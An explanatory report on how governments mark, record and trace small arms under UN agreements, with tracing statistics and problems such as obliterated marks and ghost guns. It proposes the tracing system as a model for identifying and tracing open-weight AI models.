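# Marking and tracing of small arms as a model for tracking open AI model weights

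## Why do governments trace small arms instead of eliminating them?

Small arms and light weapons are weapons that one person, or a crew of two or three, can carry and fire, from pistols to portable missile launchers. Armies and police forces nearly everywhere use them, and in many countries civilians own them too. Governments have never agreed to abolish them, but they have agreed to have manufacturers put a unique mark on each weapon, to keep records of who holds it, to trace it when it reaches someone who should not have it, and to control its movement across borders. Four international agreements, the oldest from 2001, set out how to do this. Artificial intelligence now poses a problem that looks similar in some ways, because some developers publish their AI models for anyone to download. Researchers are working on methods to identify those models and trace their origins.

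### A billion guns

The usual figure of one billion firearms worldwide is for 2017 and comes from the Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva. Its *Global Firearms Holdings* puts 857 million (85 per cent) in civilian hands, 133 million in military arsenals and 23 million with law enforcement agencies. US civilians alone hold about four in ten of all firearms, according to a Small Arms Survey press release. There does not seem to be a newer global count. A senior UN disarmament official still spoke of "more than 1 billion firearms" when he briefed the Security Council in November 2025, according to the United Nations' *Briefing Security Council, UN, Civil Society Leaders Sound Alarm*.

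The institute's previous estimate, from 2007, was 875 million. *Framing the issue of firearms and the consequences of their illicit trafficking*, a teaching module from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, reports that the estimated total has since risen by 15.7 per cent and civilian holdings by 32 per cent, while the military figure has fallen from about 200 million to 133 million. Both estimates are rough. States often classify their military stocks, and data on civilian owners are scattered, so some of the change may reflect better counting. The civilian category also covers gangs and armed groups, so the figure of 857 million includes more than lawfully owned firearms.

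Few people doubt that the total is still growing. Nicolas Florquin of the Small Arms Survey says in Swissinfo's *Global firearm count surpasses one billion* that the world's stock increases every year, with 13 million new guns a year for the American market alone. (The same article has the total doubling in 20 years, which does not fit the institute's own figures.)

A firearm works for many decades, UNODC notes, so each year's production adds to a stock that hardly wears out. Estimates of the number of rifles made of just two common twentieth-century military types range from 47 million to 112 million, and most of those rifles are probably still in service or in storage. The width of that range reflects how poor the records are. Wars spread old weapons further. After the 2011 conflict in Libya, weapons from the country surfaced in Niger, Burkina Faso and Nigeria, some of them with extremist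 groups, according to UN News' *From Libyan deserts to 3D-printed guns*. Even if all production stopped tomorrow, the guns already in circulation would be a problem for the rest of the century.

### Why states keep them, and where illicit guns come from

States regard small arms as necessary for defence and policing. In the preamble to the United Nations' *Programme of Action to Prevent, Combat and Eradicate the Illicit Trade* (2001), they reaffirmed each state's right to manufacture, import and retain small arms for its self-defence and security needs, and cited Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises the right of self-defence. Many governments at the conference resisted any attempt to limit the legal trade, according to the Small Arms Survey (2002), and Human Rights Watch called the resulting text a "Program of Inaction".

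In *Supranational small arms control and the challenges of dichotomization*, the legal scholar Hiruni Alwishewa of the University of Geneva reviews three decades of these negotiations and concludes that an outright ban remains practically infeasible for this reason. Even arms embargoes can allow some small arms exports. Under the UN embargo on Libya in 2014, states could still export small arms to certain recipients if they notified the sanctions committee and it did not object.

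Where possession is lawful, governments target diversion, the point at which a legally held or legally transferred weapon passes into illicit hands. They chose this target because most of the firearms that criminal and terrorist groups acquire come originally from legal sources, according to UNODC. That claim is a judgement rather than a measurement, since nobody has good data on the size of the illicit trade, but it fits what investigators find and how the industry works. Factories account for about 95 per cent of world production and craft workshops for the rest, so nearly every gun starts out in a place where a government can require a mark and a record.

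UNODC's *Sources of illicit firearms* describes how guns can leave the legal market at every stage of their life. A factory worker may steal a pistol before it is marked, or rebels may loot an army depot. A broker may forge the paperwork for a shipment, or label the crates "machine parts" and send them to a country other than the one in the documents. Burglars take guns from homes and cars, and some dealers fabricate licences. A gun can even become illicit without moving, when its owner loses the licence for it. In all these cases the gun had a last lawful holder, and anyone who can identify that holder has a place to start investigating.

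Some guns have no such history. Researchers examined more than 14,000 firearms seized in São Paulo in 2011 and 2012, and 48 per cent of the submachine guns among them were reportedly homemade. Criminals also convert blank-firing pistols into lethal ones and restore deactivated weapons. The dealer who supplied the weapons for the *Charlie Hebdo* attack in Paris in January 2015 was selling guns as deactivated souvenirs, which a buyer could reactivate by removing pins from the barrel. Researchers documented more than 200 incidents with 3D-printed weapons in 2023, Swissinfo reports, and a gun printed at home may have no maker's record to consult.

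Alwishewa's more basic objection is that agreements focused on the illicit trade leave its main source, legal exports, alone. She argues that illicit markets grow along with legal exports, above all around war zones, where weapons trickle from one conflict into the next. This is a serious criticism because tracing can show where a gun entered the illicit market but doesn't by itself reduce the number of guns that could end up there. She proposes regulating legal and illicit transfers together, which still stops well short of abolition.

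### The four agreements

Two of the four agreements are legally binding on the states that join them. The other two are politically binding, which means that governments have promised to follow them without taking on a legal duty to do so.

The Firearms Protocol came first. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 31 May 2001, and it entered into force on 3 July 2005. It supplements the UN convention against organised crime and treats guns as a matter for police and courts. States that join must license gun makers, require marks on firearms and make unlicensed manufacture a crime. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, describes it in *The Firearms Protocol* as the only legally binding global instrument against illicit manufacturing of and trafficking in firearms, their parts and ammunition.

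The Programme of Action, which is politically binding, followed in July 2001 from separate talks about war and disarmament. Governments agreed to ensure that licensed manufacturers mark every weapon, to keep records for as long as possible, to secure their stockpiles, and to weigh the risk of diversion before authorising exports. They meet regularly to review progress, most recently in New York from 1 to 5 June 2026, according to SEESAC (2026), a UN-backed arms control centre for south-eastern Europe.

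The International Tracing Instrument dates from 8 December 2005 and sets common standards for marking small arms, keeping records and cooperating between states in tracing. Most of the governments that declared a position wanted a treaty. The United States opposed one throughout, and Egypt, Israel and Japan leaned against one too. Small Arms Survey's *Connecting the Dots* lists the arguments for a political text instead. Such a text would take effect at once, without waiting for enough states to ratify it, and would apply to every UN member, including all the countries that produce small arms. The negotiators accepted a political text only on the last evening of their mandate, when the talks were close to collapse.

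The Arms Trade Treaty, which is legally binding and has been in force since 24 December 2014, regulates international trade in conventional arms, including small arms. The treaty's website lists 118 member states, of which Ecuador is the latest, and another 25 that have signed but not ratified. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs 2026), a presentation by an official of the treaty's secretariat, gave the same membership total in late August. The United States and Russia, two of the largest exporters, have not ratified the treaty.

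Support for this framework is still very wide, though the United States has recently dissented. On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a resolution against the illicit trade in small arms, which Japan, Colombia and South Africa had put forward. It passed by 178 votes to one, with no abstentions, and only the United States voted against it, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). From 2022 to 2025 the committee had adopted the resolution by consensus.

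### Models that anyone can download

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists mostly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. The weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer sets them by training, in which a program adjusts them a little at a time until the model does well on a huge number of examples. Anyone who has the weights and some fairly standard code can run the model.

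Many leading developers keep their weights on their own servers, where they can filter users' requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. Other developers publish the weights as files. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the capable open-weight models. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, and others run on a personal device.

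People who download a model can change it, and most ways of doing so are cheap compared with training a model from scratch. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data, usually shifting its weights by small amounts, so that it picks up a new skill or manner or loses an old restriction. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller version loses some quality but fits on much cheaper machines. Merging combines the weights of two or more models. The simplest method averages two models of the same design weight by weight, so that a weight of 0.2 in one and 0.4 in the other becomes 0.3.

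All three methods yield a derivative model, whose weights descend from those of the original. In distillation, by contrast, a developer trains a new model to behave like the original by using the original's outputs, without copying its weights. The developer can do this without access to the original's files.

These steps can follow one another. One person fine-tunes a model and publishes the result, a second merges it with another model, and a third quantizes the merged model and uploads it. Hugging Face, the company that runs the best-known public repository, hosts millions of models, and many of them derive from a much smaller number of originals.

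A developer who regrets publishing a model has few options. The developer can take the files down, which slows the spread, or release a safer replacement and hope that people switch to it. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, recommends both where needed but says that nobody can roll back an open release. Copies on other people's machines keep working without the developer's servers. Safety training also offers limited protection. The institute found that users could undo the tamper-resistant training methods of the time in minutes, with a few dozen training examples.

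How much this matters depends on what the models can do. Open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones, but the gap has been narrowing. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. The estimate does not cover other abilities, where the gap may be different. If the estimate holds, about half a year after a hacking skill first appears in a closed model, anyone will be able to download an open-weight model that has it, and no one will be able to withdraw that model.

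Many people have lawful uses for open models, as they do for guns, and no country wants to give up either alone. The UK AI Security Institute calls open models the lifeblood of open research and says they increase transparency and make the market less concentrated. Hedlin argues that an American ban would hand the world market to China and leave everyone less safe. He notes that some AI safety experts expect a ban anyway.

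A developer or a government can still hold back an AI model that looks too dangerous, because a few developers make the most capable models and each release is a single decision. Gun policy has no equivalent option, and the institute counts this one as a strong defence. Holding back new models does not help with those that are already public, and eliminating those is even less realistic than eliminating guns, because police can melt down a rifle but cannot find every copy of a file.

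### The comparison

The methods that governments use for guns might also work for published models. The small arms system has four functions, and each has a possible counterpart for models.

| Function | Small arms | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Mark | The manufacturer puts a unique mark on each weapon, which leads to the country, the maker and the serial number. | Researchers look for a pattern already present in the weights or behaviour, or the developer puts one there on purpose. |
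| Record | Manufacturers, dealers and states note who made, held and transferred the weapon. | Developers and hosting sites note who published a model and which earlier models it came from. |
| Trace | Investigators follow a seized weapon from its maker or importer through its recorded holders to the point of diversion. | Investigators work back from a misused model to its ancestors and, if they can, to the people who altered it. |
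| Control transfer | States license exports and weigh the risk of diversion. | Governments, developers or hosting sites limit who may receive the weights. |

Two differences are plain from the start. A serial number singles out one gun among thousands of the same design, whereas all copies of a published file are identical. A pattern in the weights can therefore tell an investigator which model this is, but not whose copy, unless the developer gave each recipient a slightly different version. Diversion is also harder to locate. With guns there is a line between people who may have the weapon and people who may not. A developer who publishes weights has let everyone in, so the wrongful step has to come later, when somebody alters the model for a harmful purpose or uses it to do harm. (Stolen weights are another matter, since there the thief does take something that was meant to stay private.)

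Nobody appears to have worked out the comparison with small arms in any detail. Hedlin draws on nuclear power instead, comparing sharing safety methods for open models with China to the United States sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute come closer, discussing ways to study a model's "heritage" and watermark its weights. They concede that people can get around these techniques with some effort, but think the techniques could still be useful, "much like fingerprinting in criminal forensics". They think the main obstacle is likely to be getting the sites that distribute models to build in such checks, more than the science.

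## How is a seized gun traced to the point where it became illegal?

When police seize a gun, the records that show where it left the legal market are often in another country. The United Nations' *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* (the Tracing Instrument) of December 2005 sets the rules for obtaining them. Investigators follow the records forward in time from the factory or the importer, because illicit sellers keep no records.

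The UN experts who prepared the talks had expected a trace to normally end with the last person or group to possess the weapon. According to the Small Arms Survey, whose account of the talks was written by an adviser to the chairman, the negotiators left this out of the instrument's definition of tracing because they thought it might happen only in exceptional cases.

### Which guns a state may trace

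A state may ask for help tracing any small arm found on its territory that it considers illicit. Under the Tracing Instrument, a gun is illicit if it is illegal in the country where it was found, was transferred in breach of a UN arms embargo, was transferred without a licence, was made or assembled without a licence, or lacks the marks that the instrument requires.

If police find an unmarked rifle, the missing mark is reason enough to ask another government to trace it. They don't have to show first that anyone stole or smuggled it. They will have less information to give, though, because the design may identify the maker but not the individual rifle.

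The government that receives a tracing request cannot dispute that the gun is illicit. The Small Arms Survey considers this crucial because a reluctant government could otherwise block a trace by arguing about the law. But it says that requiring the requesting state to include a legal justification somewhat hinders efficient tracing.

### The mark

States may choose how to mark guns, but they have agreed that a mark must be on an exposed surface, visible without tools, easy to recognise and read, durable and, as far as technically possible, recoverable, so that a laboratory can bring back a number that someone has filed off. Stamping is cheap and gives the best chance of recovery, according to reference cards from the Small Arms Survey, but it often doesn't suit a fully assembled gun. Laser engraving is fast and sharp, but the cards list laser marks as unrecoverable after removal.

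The main mark is applied at the factory and consists of the maker's name, the country of manufacture and a serial number. Countries that already used a code of simple geometric symbols with numbers or letters may keep it if all states can readily identify the country from it. One Chinese manufacturer's symbol, for example, is the number 66 inside a triangle. In its guide to tracing weapons in conflicts, the Small Arms Survey doubts that many of these symbols meet this condition and compares learning them to learning an extended alphabet. States also agreed to encourage makers to add the year, model and calibre.

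The mark should be on a part that the gun cannot work without, such as the frame of a pistol or the receiver of a rifle, which houses the moving parts. Anyone who destroys that part to remove the number also destroys the gun. Further marks on the barrel or slide are optional.

A second, simpler mark shows the country of import and, where possible, the year. The Small Arms Survey guide pictures a rifle with a Russian factory's arrow-in-a-triangle symbol, the year 1974 and another triangle that the Iraqi military used before 2003. An investigator who recognises the Iraqi mark can begin with Iraq's records instead of the factory's, which can save a great deal of work.

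The Firearms Protocol makes import marks compulsory for the states that have joined it. Many delegations wanted the Tracing Instrument to do the same, but others worried about the cost, and Belgium brokered a compromise under which states require import marks "to the extent possible". In 2012, fewer than 10 per cent of the states that submitted reports said they ensured such marking, according to *The International Tracing Instrument* (2018), a study by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

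The standard is lower for guns that armies and police forces already held in 2005. States agreed to ensure that these are "duly marked", but the marks need not include everything a factory mark does. The wording covers guns that the forces hold for their own use, which may leave out others in their stores. If a state permanently transfers an inadequately marked gun from its stocks to civilians, it has to add a mark that identifies the country. It must also either mark and record any illicit guns it finds or destroy them, and store them securely until then.

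All of this assumes a metal gun with fixed parts. Many newer guns have plastic frames, on which marks wear off and are hard to recover. Most manufacturers now seem to put the number on a metal plate set into the plastic, or on metal that shows through a small window. *Technological Developments in Small Arms* (Nicolin, Domit and colleagues, 2026) reports several cases in which people removed the plate without seriously damaging the gun.

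Modular guns cause a different problem, because the owner can swap their main parts. A rifle may have an upper and a lower receiver, and companies in different countries may make compatible parts but put the main serial number on different ones. Merged AI models raise a similar problem, since their weights come from more than one original model. In 2024 governments set up an expert group on plastic, modular and 3D-printed weapons. It first met in June 2026 and will meet again in 2028.

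### The record

A serial number can be used to trace a gun only if someone has recorded where the gun went. The Small Arms Survey cards include a sample manufacturing record that lists the maker (Intratec, Miami), the country (USA), the serial number (324907), the year (1993), the type (semi-automatic handgun), the model (TEC-DC9) and the calibre (9 × 19 mm). A sample import record lists the importer, the year of import, the current owner and the previous owners.

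States have promised to keep accurate and comprehensive records of all marked small arms on their territory, indefinitely if they can. They must keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and all others, including import and export records, for at least 20. Companies that go out of business must hand their records over to the state. The Tracing Instrument contains little else about record-keeping because, according to the Small Arms Survey, governments tend to treat the registration of civilian guns as a domestic matter, and many had constitutional limits to consider.

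These periods are short compared with the working life of a rifle. A state that kept records only for the minimum period could by now have thrown away its record of a rifle exported in early 2006. The Firearms Protocol requires only ten years, and the Arms Trade Treaty also sets a shorter period than the Tracing Instrument does.

Some of the experts UNIDIR brought together in February 2018 said their countries kept records forever, while others found it hard to keep them beyond 20 years. Several wanted each country to have one central database that officials could search when tracing a gun, but a few said their national laws might not allow it.

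### The request

Each government names a point of contact for tracing, and the UN circulates the contact details. A government requesting a trace must explain why the gun is illicit and, as far as possible, how it was found. It must also give the gun's markings, type and calibre, and say how it will use the information. The government that receives the request must acknowledge it within a reasonable time and promptly provide all the relevant information it has, but neither step has a deadline in days or weeks.

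A government may delay its answer, give only part of it or refuse altogether on four grounds:

- The answer would compromise a criminal investigation that is under way.
- It would break a law that protects confidential information.
- The requesting state cannot guarantee to keep the information confidential.
- National security requires it, in a manner consistent with the UN Charter.

A government that uses one of these exceptions must explain why, and the requesting state may ask for clarification. If a request lacks details, the government may ask for them but may not refuse for that reason. The Small Arms Survey concedes that the exceptions give broad cover to any government that wants to avoid answering, but thinks the duty to explain will at least help the requesting state judge whether a refusal is in good faith. The Tracing Instrument sets up no body that could overrule a refusal.

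Under these rules, only states have a right to an answer when they request a trace. UN peacekeepers and the panels that monitor arms embargoes can also send requests, but governments don't have to reply unless the Security Council orders them to. In 2006 and 2007, governments responded to only about 30 per cent of the panels' requests, according to the Small Arms Survey guide.

The negotiators had almost no interest in creating a new tracing organisation, even a modest clearing house, so they turned to Interpol, the international police organisation. Each member country has a national bureau, and a secure network connects the bureaus. Police send a trace request to their own bureau, which forwards it to the bureau in the country where the gun was made or last imported. That bureau passes it to whoever has the records, such as a manufacturer or an export authority.

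Interpol also offers a catalogue, maintained by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, that helps police identify a gun correctly. By 2009 it had more than 250,000 entries. Police forces can also record and trace illicit weapons in Interpol's iARMS database. Interpol can help with an investigation if a state asks, but companies and national authorities keep the records of who made, bought and stored a gun.

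### One rifle, three countries

Suppose police stop a smuggler in 2026 and find an assault rifle in his car. They don't know that a factory in a second country made the rifle in 2008 and exported it in 2009 to a third country, where the army kept it in a depot until thieves stole it in 2017.

The police start by recording the model, the maker's mark, any import mark and the whole serial number, including its letters. These details are often recorded wrongly. UN agencies listed about 28,000 weapons in three post-conflict collection programmes, and the Small Arms Survey found that 75 per cent of the entries were too inaccurate for a trace. Police in Kosovo had often entered the model designation as the serial number. If the police in this example make the same mistake, the factory will find no record or the record of a different rifle. Photographs of every mark would let an expert correct the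 error later.

The police then search their own country's registers. A match would mean that the rifle became illegal in that country. If there is no match, they can presume that somebody imported it illegally, according to *Marking and Tracing Small Arms and Light Weapons (SALW)*, a training course for officials (Ashkenazi, Beeck and Isikozlu, 2007). The police also check iARMS. If the third country reported the theft there, a match could lead them directly to its army. Otherwise they need help from two foreign governments.

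The first request goes to the country of manufacture. Officials there need the factory's production record to confirm that the serial number is genuine. They also need an export licence, packing list or shipping document that shows who received this particular rifle. The trace stops here if the factory has closed and its files have disappeared, or if the papers give the size of the shipment but no serial numbers.

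The trace can also stop for reasons unrelated to the records. The experts at the UNIDIR meeting described countries that have no law on tracing, and others where the agency in charge of tracing has no link to the security forces that hold the data. The government may also refuse, perhaps because export contracts are confidential under its law. If the request succeeds, the government replies that the factory shipped the rifle to the third country's defence ministry in 2009. An import mark would have made this step unnecessary.

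The second request goes to the importing country. Its import records should show that the rifle arrived, and the army's inventories should show which unit had it and when it went missing. If the depot's stock checks list the rifle in 2016 but not in 2018, investigators know it was diverted from the depot between those checks and can ask who had access to the depot then.

However, the army may have recorded only how many rifles each unit had, nobody may have noticed the theft, or an officer may have covered it up. The government can also refuse to answer on grounds of national security, and may be tempted to if its army has been losing weapons. The rifle's age should not be an obstacle here, since the state has promised to keep its import records until at least 2029, but it might be for a rifle delivered in the 1990s.

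Even a successful trace ends at the depot. Police need ordinary detective work to identify the thieves and to learn what happened to the gun in the nine years between the theft and the seizure.

A real trace in Liberia in 2003, before the Tracing Instrument existed, took fewer steps. A UN panel noticed large numbers of Serbian M70 rifles among both government troops and rebels, and sent some of the serial numbers to the defence ministry in Belgrade. The ministry confirmed that the manufacturer, Zastava, had made the rifles in 2001 and 2002, and matched them to a shipment for Nigeria arranged by Temex, a Belgrade company. The panel had already found that the Nigerian end-user certificate, the document that names the final recipient, was forged. The weapons had gone directly to the forces of Liberia's president, Charles Taylor, in breach of a UN embargo. Serbia then revoked all of Temex's arms-trading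 licences.

The Small Arms Survey calls this a textbook example but also a rare success. Conditions were unusually good because the rifles were almost new, Belgrade still had the records and was willing to share them, and the panel had already investigated the shipment.

### Why the agreement is political and leaves out ammunition

The General Assembly called for the negotiations in December 2003 but did not decide whether the result would be legally binding or whether it would cover ammunition. Delegates met for three two-week sessions between June 2004 and June 2005, led by the Swiss ambassador Anton Thalmann. After the first four days, they closed the meetings to outside groups, both for and against stricter gun control.

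The European Union and the countries of Latin America, the Caribbean and sub-Saharan Africa wanted a treaty. They and other supporters argued that a treaty would carry more weight, that governments would be more likely to comply with it, and that some governments needed one to change their own laws. They said a merely political text would signal weak commitment and set a bad example for other arms talks.

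The United States and the few others who preferred a political text argued that it would take effect at once and apply to everyone. They also thought that six weeks was too short to negotiate a treaty, that some states would find it difficult to ratify one, and that governments would promise less if the promises were legally binding. They denied that a state needed a treaty to change its laws.

The Small Arms Survey reports that none of these arguments seems to have changed any minds. The majority gave way on the last evening, 17 June 2005, to save what the talks had achieved on marking, records and cooperation and to preserve the custom of deciding by consensus. But it did win some points. Several states had wanted to cover only weapons built to military specifications, which would have excluded most civilian guns, but the final definition has no such limit. States may also strengthen the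 agreement at later review conferences or make parts of it legally binding.

Experience since then partly supports both sides. The promise to keep records for 20 or 30 years goes further than the corresponding duties in the two treaties, as opponents of a treaty predicted. But the experts at UNIDIR's meeting widely agreed that requests with no basis in national or regional law often get unsatisfactory answers. Some countries' laws forbid replies to requests from non-governmental bodies.

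States still find it difficult to reach consensus. At the June 2026 meeting on small arms, the United States and Iran delayed the final document by objecting to what they called gendered language, according to Pax Christi International's *Report on the Ninth Biennial Meeting of States* (2026). The new expert group on plastic, modular and printed weapons must also agree on its recommendations by consensus.

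The United States and the European Union disagreed again over whether to include ammunition. Opponents pointed out that the negotiators' mandate did not mention it. Supporters replied that the term "small arms and light weapons" implicitly included ammunition, as it had in a UN expert panel's 1997 definition. The experts who prepared the talks had not worked out how to mark and trace ammunition, which made the supporters' task much harder. In the final hours, the two sides agreed to leave ammunition out and recommend a separate UN process.

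There were also practical reasons for hesitation. Factories make small-calibre cartridges by the million and usually identify them by a lot number that covers a whole production batch. If a factory divides one lot among several buyers, the number on a loose cartridge cannot show which buyer lost it. IANSA (2021), a network of groups that campaign for gun control, notes that a trace can still succeed if a whole lot goes to a single recipient, such as an army, and someone records the transfer properly.

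Published AI models, whose copies are all identical, resemble cartridges more than rifles in this respect.

The separate process led to an agreement, the Global Framework for Through-life Conventional Ammunition Management. States have not yet held their first meeting under it. UNIDIR's *Supporting substantive preparations for the First Meeting of States* (2026) describes expert webinars to help them prepare.

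## How often does tracing succeed, and does it reduce trafficking?

Nobody knows how often tracing succeeds worldwide, because most governments publish no figures. Available figures range from about a quarter of guns to about three quarters, mostly because their compilers counted different things. There is much less evidence on whether tracing reduces trafficking, and the best of it comes from one gun shop near Milwaukee.

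### The official success rate

In 2015, UN members promised to reduce illicit arms flows significantly by 2030 as part of a set of development goals. Nobody can measure an underground trade directly, so the UN tracks the share of seized, found or surrendered arms whose illicit origin the authorities have established. UNODC and UNODA compile this measure, called indicator 16.4.2, from questionnaires that governments fill in.

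According to the United Nations' *SDG indicator metadata* (2024), a gun counts as a success if the authorities establish how it left legal hands, whether through a trace or by other means, such as intelligence. Statisticians then divide the successes by the number of guns that the authorities could in principle have traced. They leave out guns that never had a unique mark and guns whose marks somebody has erased or altered. Suppose a country takes in 1,000 guns:

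| What happened | Guns | How the gun counts |
|---|---|---|
| The gun had no usable mark | 200 | Left out |
| Police found it in their own national register | 120 | Success |
| A foreign register showed its last legal holder | 30 | Success |
| Police learned its origin by other means | 74 | Success |
| Police tried a trace but got too little information | 176 | Failure |
| The trace is still pending | 100 | Failure |
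| Nobody tried to trace it | 300 | Failure |

This country successfully traced 224 of 800 guns, or 28 per cent. Its share would be 22 per cent if it included the 200 guns without usable marks. Excluding such guns makes tracing look more successful than it is in countries where criminals make their own guns or file off the numbers. A low share is also hard to interpret, since it may mean that the records are bad or just that the police don't ask for them.

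The real figure that researchers usually cite is also 28 per cent. *Small Arms and Light Weapons Flows and Transfer Controls* (Giezendanner, Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports that it comes from a UN analysis of data from only 14 states.

Between 2018 and 2023, 115 states returned the UNODC questionnaire at least once, but only 29 gave data that the UN could use for the indicator. Coverage has since improved a little. Our World in Data's copy of the UN database, *Proportion of seized, found or surrendered arms whose illicit origin or context* (2026), has at least one value for 43 countries, but none for the United States, China, India or Russia. The United Nations' latest progress report on the development goals (2026) has figures for homicide, bribery and pre-trial detention, but none for arms flows.

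The data may improve, because UNODC has revised its questionnaire to record seizures and traces in more detail and will use the answers for 2026 and 2027 in its next global firearms study (UNODC-INEGI Center of Excellence, 2026). The previous study, UNODC's *Global Study Firearms Trafficking 2020* (2020), gathered data from 81 countries and counted about 550,000 seized firearms in each of 2016 and 2017. National totals ranged from fewer than 10 to more than 300,000, so a single country can dominate any worldwide figure.

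Governments' reports under the Programme of Action give a higher tracing rate. According to UNODA's yearbook for 2024, governments collected 860,000 weapons in 2022 and 2023 and traced 41 per cent of them. Of the 100 states that reported, 21 had data on international tracing requests. Those 21 states counted 1,740 requests, of which 82 per cent received a reply and 62 per cent led to a successful trace. UNODA credits this mainly to efficient work in Jamaica and Burkina Faso.

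International tracing appears to be rare. Forty-one per cent of 860,000 is about 350,000 guns, some 200 times the number of international requests. Even if the other 79 states sent many uncounted requests, and some requests covered several guns, police must have done most of this tracing in their own countries' registers. The Tracing Instrument's rules on requests between governments therefore apply to only a small part of tracing.

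A rising success rate would not prove that trafficking had fallen. Giezendanner and colleagues note that the rate could rise because fewer illicit guns were moving, because police had improved, or because governments had become better at filling in forms. Direct reports of diversion would be more useful, but governments rarely provide them. Of 153 states that reported under the Programme of Action between 2014 and 2024, 47 said they collected information on diversion from international transfers, 25 gave a number of incidents, and four gave further detail. Some governments don't gather the information, and others consider it too sensitive to publish.

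### Tracing in conflict zones

Conflict Armament Research has sent investigators into war zones since 2011 to photograph and record weapons, ammunition and bomb components. It then asks governments, manufacturers and brokers where these items went. As a private organisation, it has no right to an answer. Its paper *A Case For Tracing* reports that the organisation sent 3,087 requests between 2015 and 2019 and received 1,238 replies, a response rate of 40 per cent. Seven European states answered more than 95 per cent of the time.

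A reply does not always complete a trace. About a quarter of the replies led the investigators to send a new request to someone further along the supply chain, and others contained nothing useful. But some governments and companies sent much more than the investigators had asked for. Their documents covered the transfer of another 162 million items, mostly counted in units as small as a cartridge or a component.

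In 30 per cent of attempted traces, the records were unavailable because they had been destroyed or discarded, their holder said they had expired, or the company or state that kept them no longer existed. The age of the weapons explains much of this. States have promised to keep export records for 20 years and manufacturing records for 30. Of the 2,578 recovered weapons that investigators could date, 71 per cent were more than 20 years old and 64 per cent were more than 30.

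Armed groups in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, use many such weapons. Conflict Armament Research's *Point-Blank* examined weapons that security forces had seized from jihadist groups there between 2015 and 2023. It found no supply source that only the jihadists used. The groups took weapons locally, as other armed groups in the region do, and at least a fifth of the seized weapons had come from the custody of eight North and West African states. The sample included more than 700 weapons, according to ReliefWeb's *Point-Blank*, a commentary on these findings. Many dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and few from after 2011.

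The Small Arms Survey saw a similar pattern in arms caches from Afghanistan, Iraq and Somalia, where the vast majority of small arms were Kalashnikov-type rifles. If the factory records of a rifle from 1965 still exist, an investigator can learn from them which government bought it during the Cold War. That is of little use for stopping the next delivery. Knowing that a particular army lost the rifle last year is much more useful, but the investigator needs that army's inventory to find this out.

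Tracing newer weapons gives investigators better leads, because the records should still exist and the people who sold the weapons are probably still in business. Inkstick's *Tracing Illicit Weapons in the Sahel* says that the first point of diversion becomes harder to find as time passes. It reports that in February 2022, security forces in central Niger seized weapons that factories in Europe and Asia had made within the previous five years. The weapons had apparently passed through Libya, which was under a UN arms embargo.

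### When the mark is missing or misleading

Criminals and armed groups often remove the marks from guns. *Obliterated Firearms Markings Documented in an African Country* (Henwood, 2023) examines 126 firearms with removed marks, mostly Kalashnikov-type rifles, which Conflict Armament Research recorded in one unnamed country over ten years. Henwood studied the scratches and grooves on each gun to work out which marks someone had removed, with what tool and how thoroughly, and gave each pattern a code so that investigators could compare guns.

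Many of the guns had similar damage, and Henwood concludes that the same group probably removed the marks, or that one person gave the instructions. Removing marks to hide a gun's origin can therefore link it to other guns. Whoever removed them seems to have known little about forensic science, because a laboratory could probably recover many of the marks. They also had a reason to leave the guns' essential parts intact, since they wanted the guns to be hard to trace but still valuable. The sample includes only guns with removed marks, so it cannot show how common removal is. UNODA began its own study of obliterated markings in 2025.

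A mark can also be false. About 2 per cent of the weapons that Conflict Armament Research traces are counterfeit, though the share is much higher in West Africa and Afghanistan. The Turkish manufacturer Girsan confirmed that it had made one of two nearly identical pistols bearing its name and that the other was an unlicensed copy. Without the company's help, a trace of the second pistol could have led investigators to an innocent exporter.

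Police can also hinder a trace by copying a genuine mark incorrectly. Nicolin and colleagues report an estimate that 20 to 40 per cent of international trace requests identify the weapon incompletely or incorrectly. The estimate comes from a single interview, so it may be quite inaccurate, but the errors they describe are easy to make, such as reading the letter I as the number 1.

Modular guns make these mistakes more likely, because a gun with swapped parts may carry two or three serial numbers from different companies. Police can trace each part only if the manufacturers recorded the numbers of all the parts and the national database lets officers search for them. Many databases contain only the main number.

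Some parts have no serial number. Sellers in several countries have offered partly finished receivers, known as "80 per cent receivers", and kits that the law did not treat as firearms. Buyers finish them at home to make "ghost guns", working firearms that nobody has marked or recorded. In one case, police investigating a homicide found a pistol assembled from unmarked factory parts and a firing mechanism made on a computer-controlled milling machine.

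The United States has the best figures on ghost guns. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court noted that police submitted about 1,600 of them for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The government told the court that its attempts to trace their owners had almost all failed. The court upheld a 2022 rule that treats some kits as firearms, so their sellers need a licence and must put serial numbers on them.

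Such a rule cannot affect people who make every controlled part themselves. The first well-known 3D-printed gun, the Liberator of 2013, fired a single shot. Its maker printed 15 of its 16 parts and used a common nail as the firing pin. By 2020 hobbyists could make the FGC-9, a semi-automatic pistol that needed no commercial gun parts, and in 2024 designers released the Urutau, a more powerful weapon that also uses no regulated parts. The design files come with detailed instructions and spread mostly through ordinary public websites. Nicolin and colleagues think governments may have more success controlling the files and know-how than controlling the printers, which have too many lawful uses to restrict.

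The head of UNODA (2026) told governments in June that changes in manufacturing were making illicit production easier and tracing harder. The UN expert group on plastic, modular and printed guns has until 2028 to recommend what to do. Nicolin and colleagues collected several proposals for it before its first meeting:

- All companies that make compatible parts for a modular gun could mark the same parts in the same way, with "(1)" before the main serial number and "(2)" before the next.
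- Police could attach good photographs to every request.
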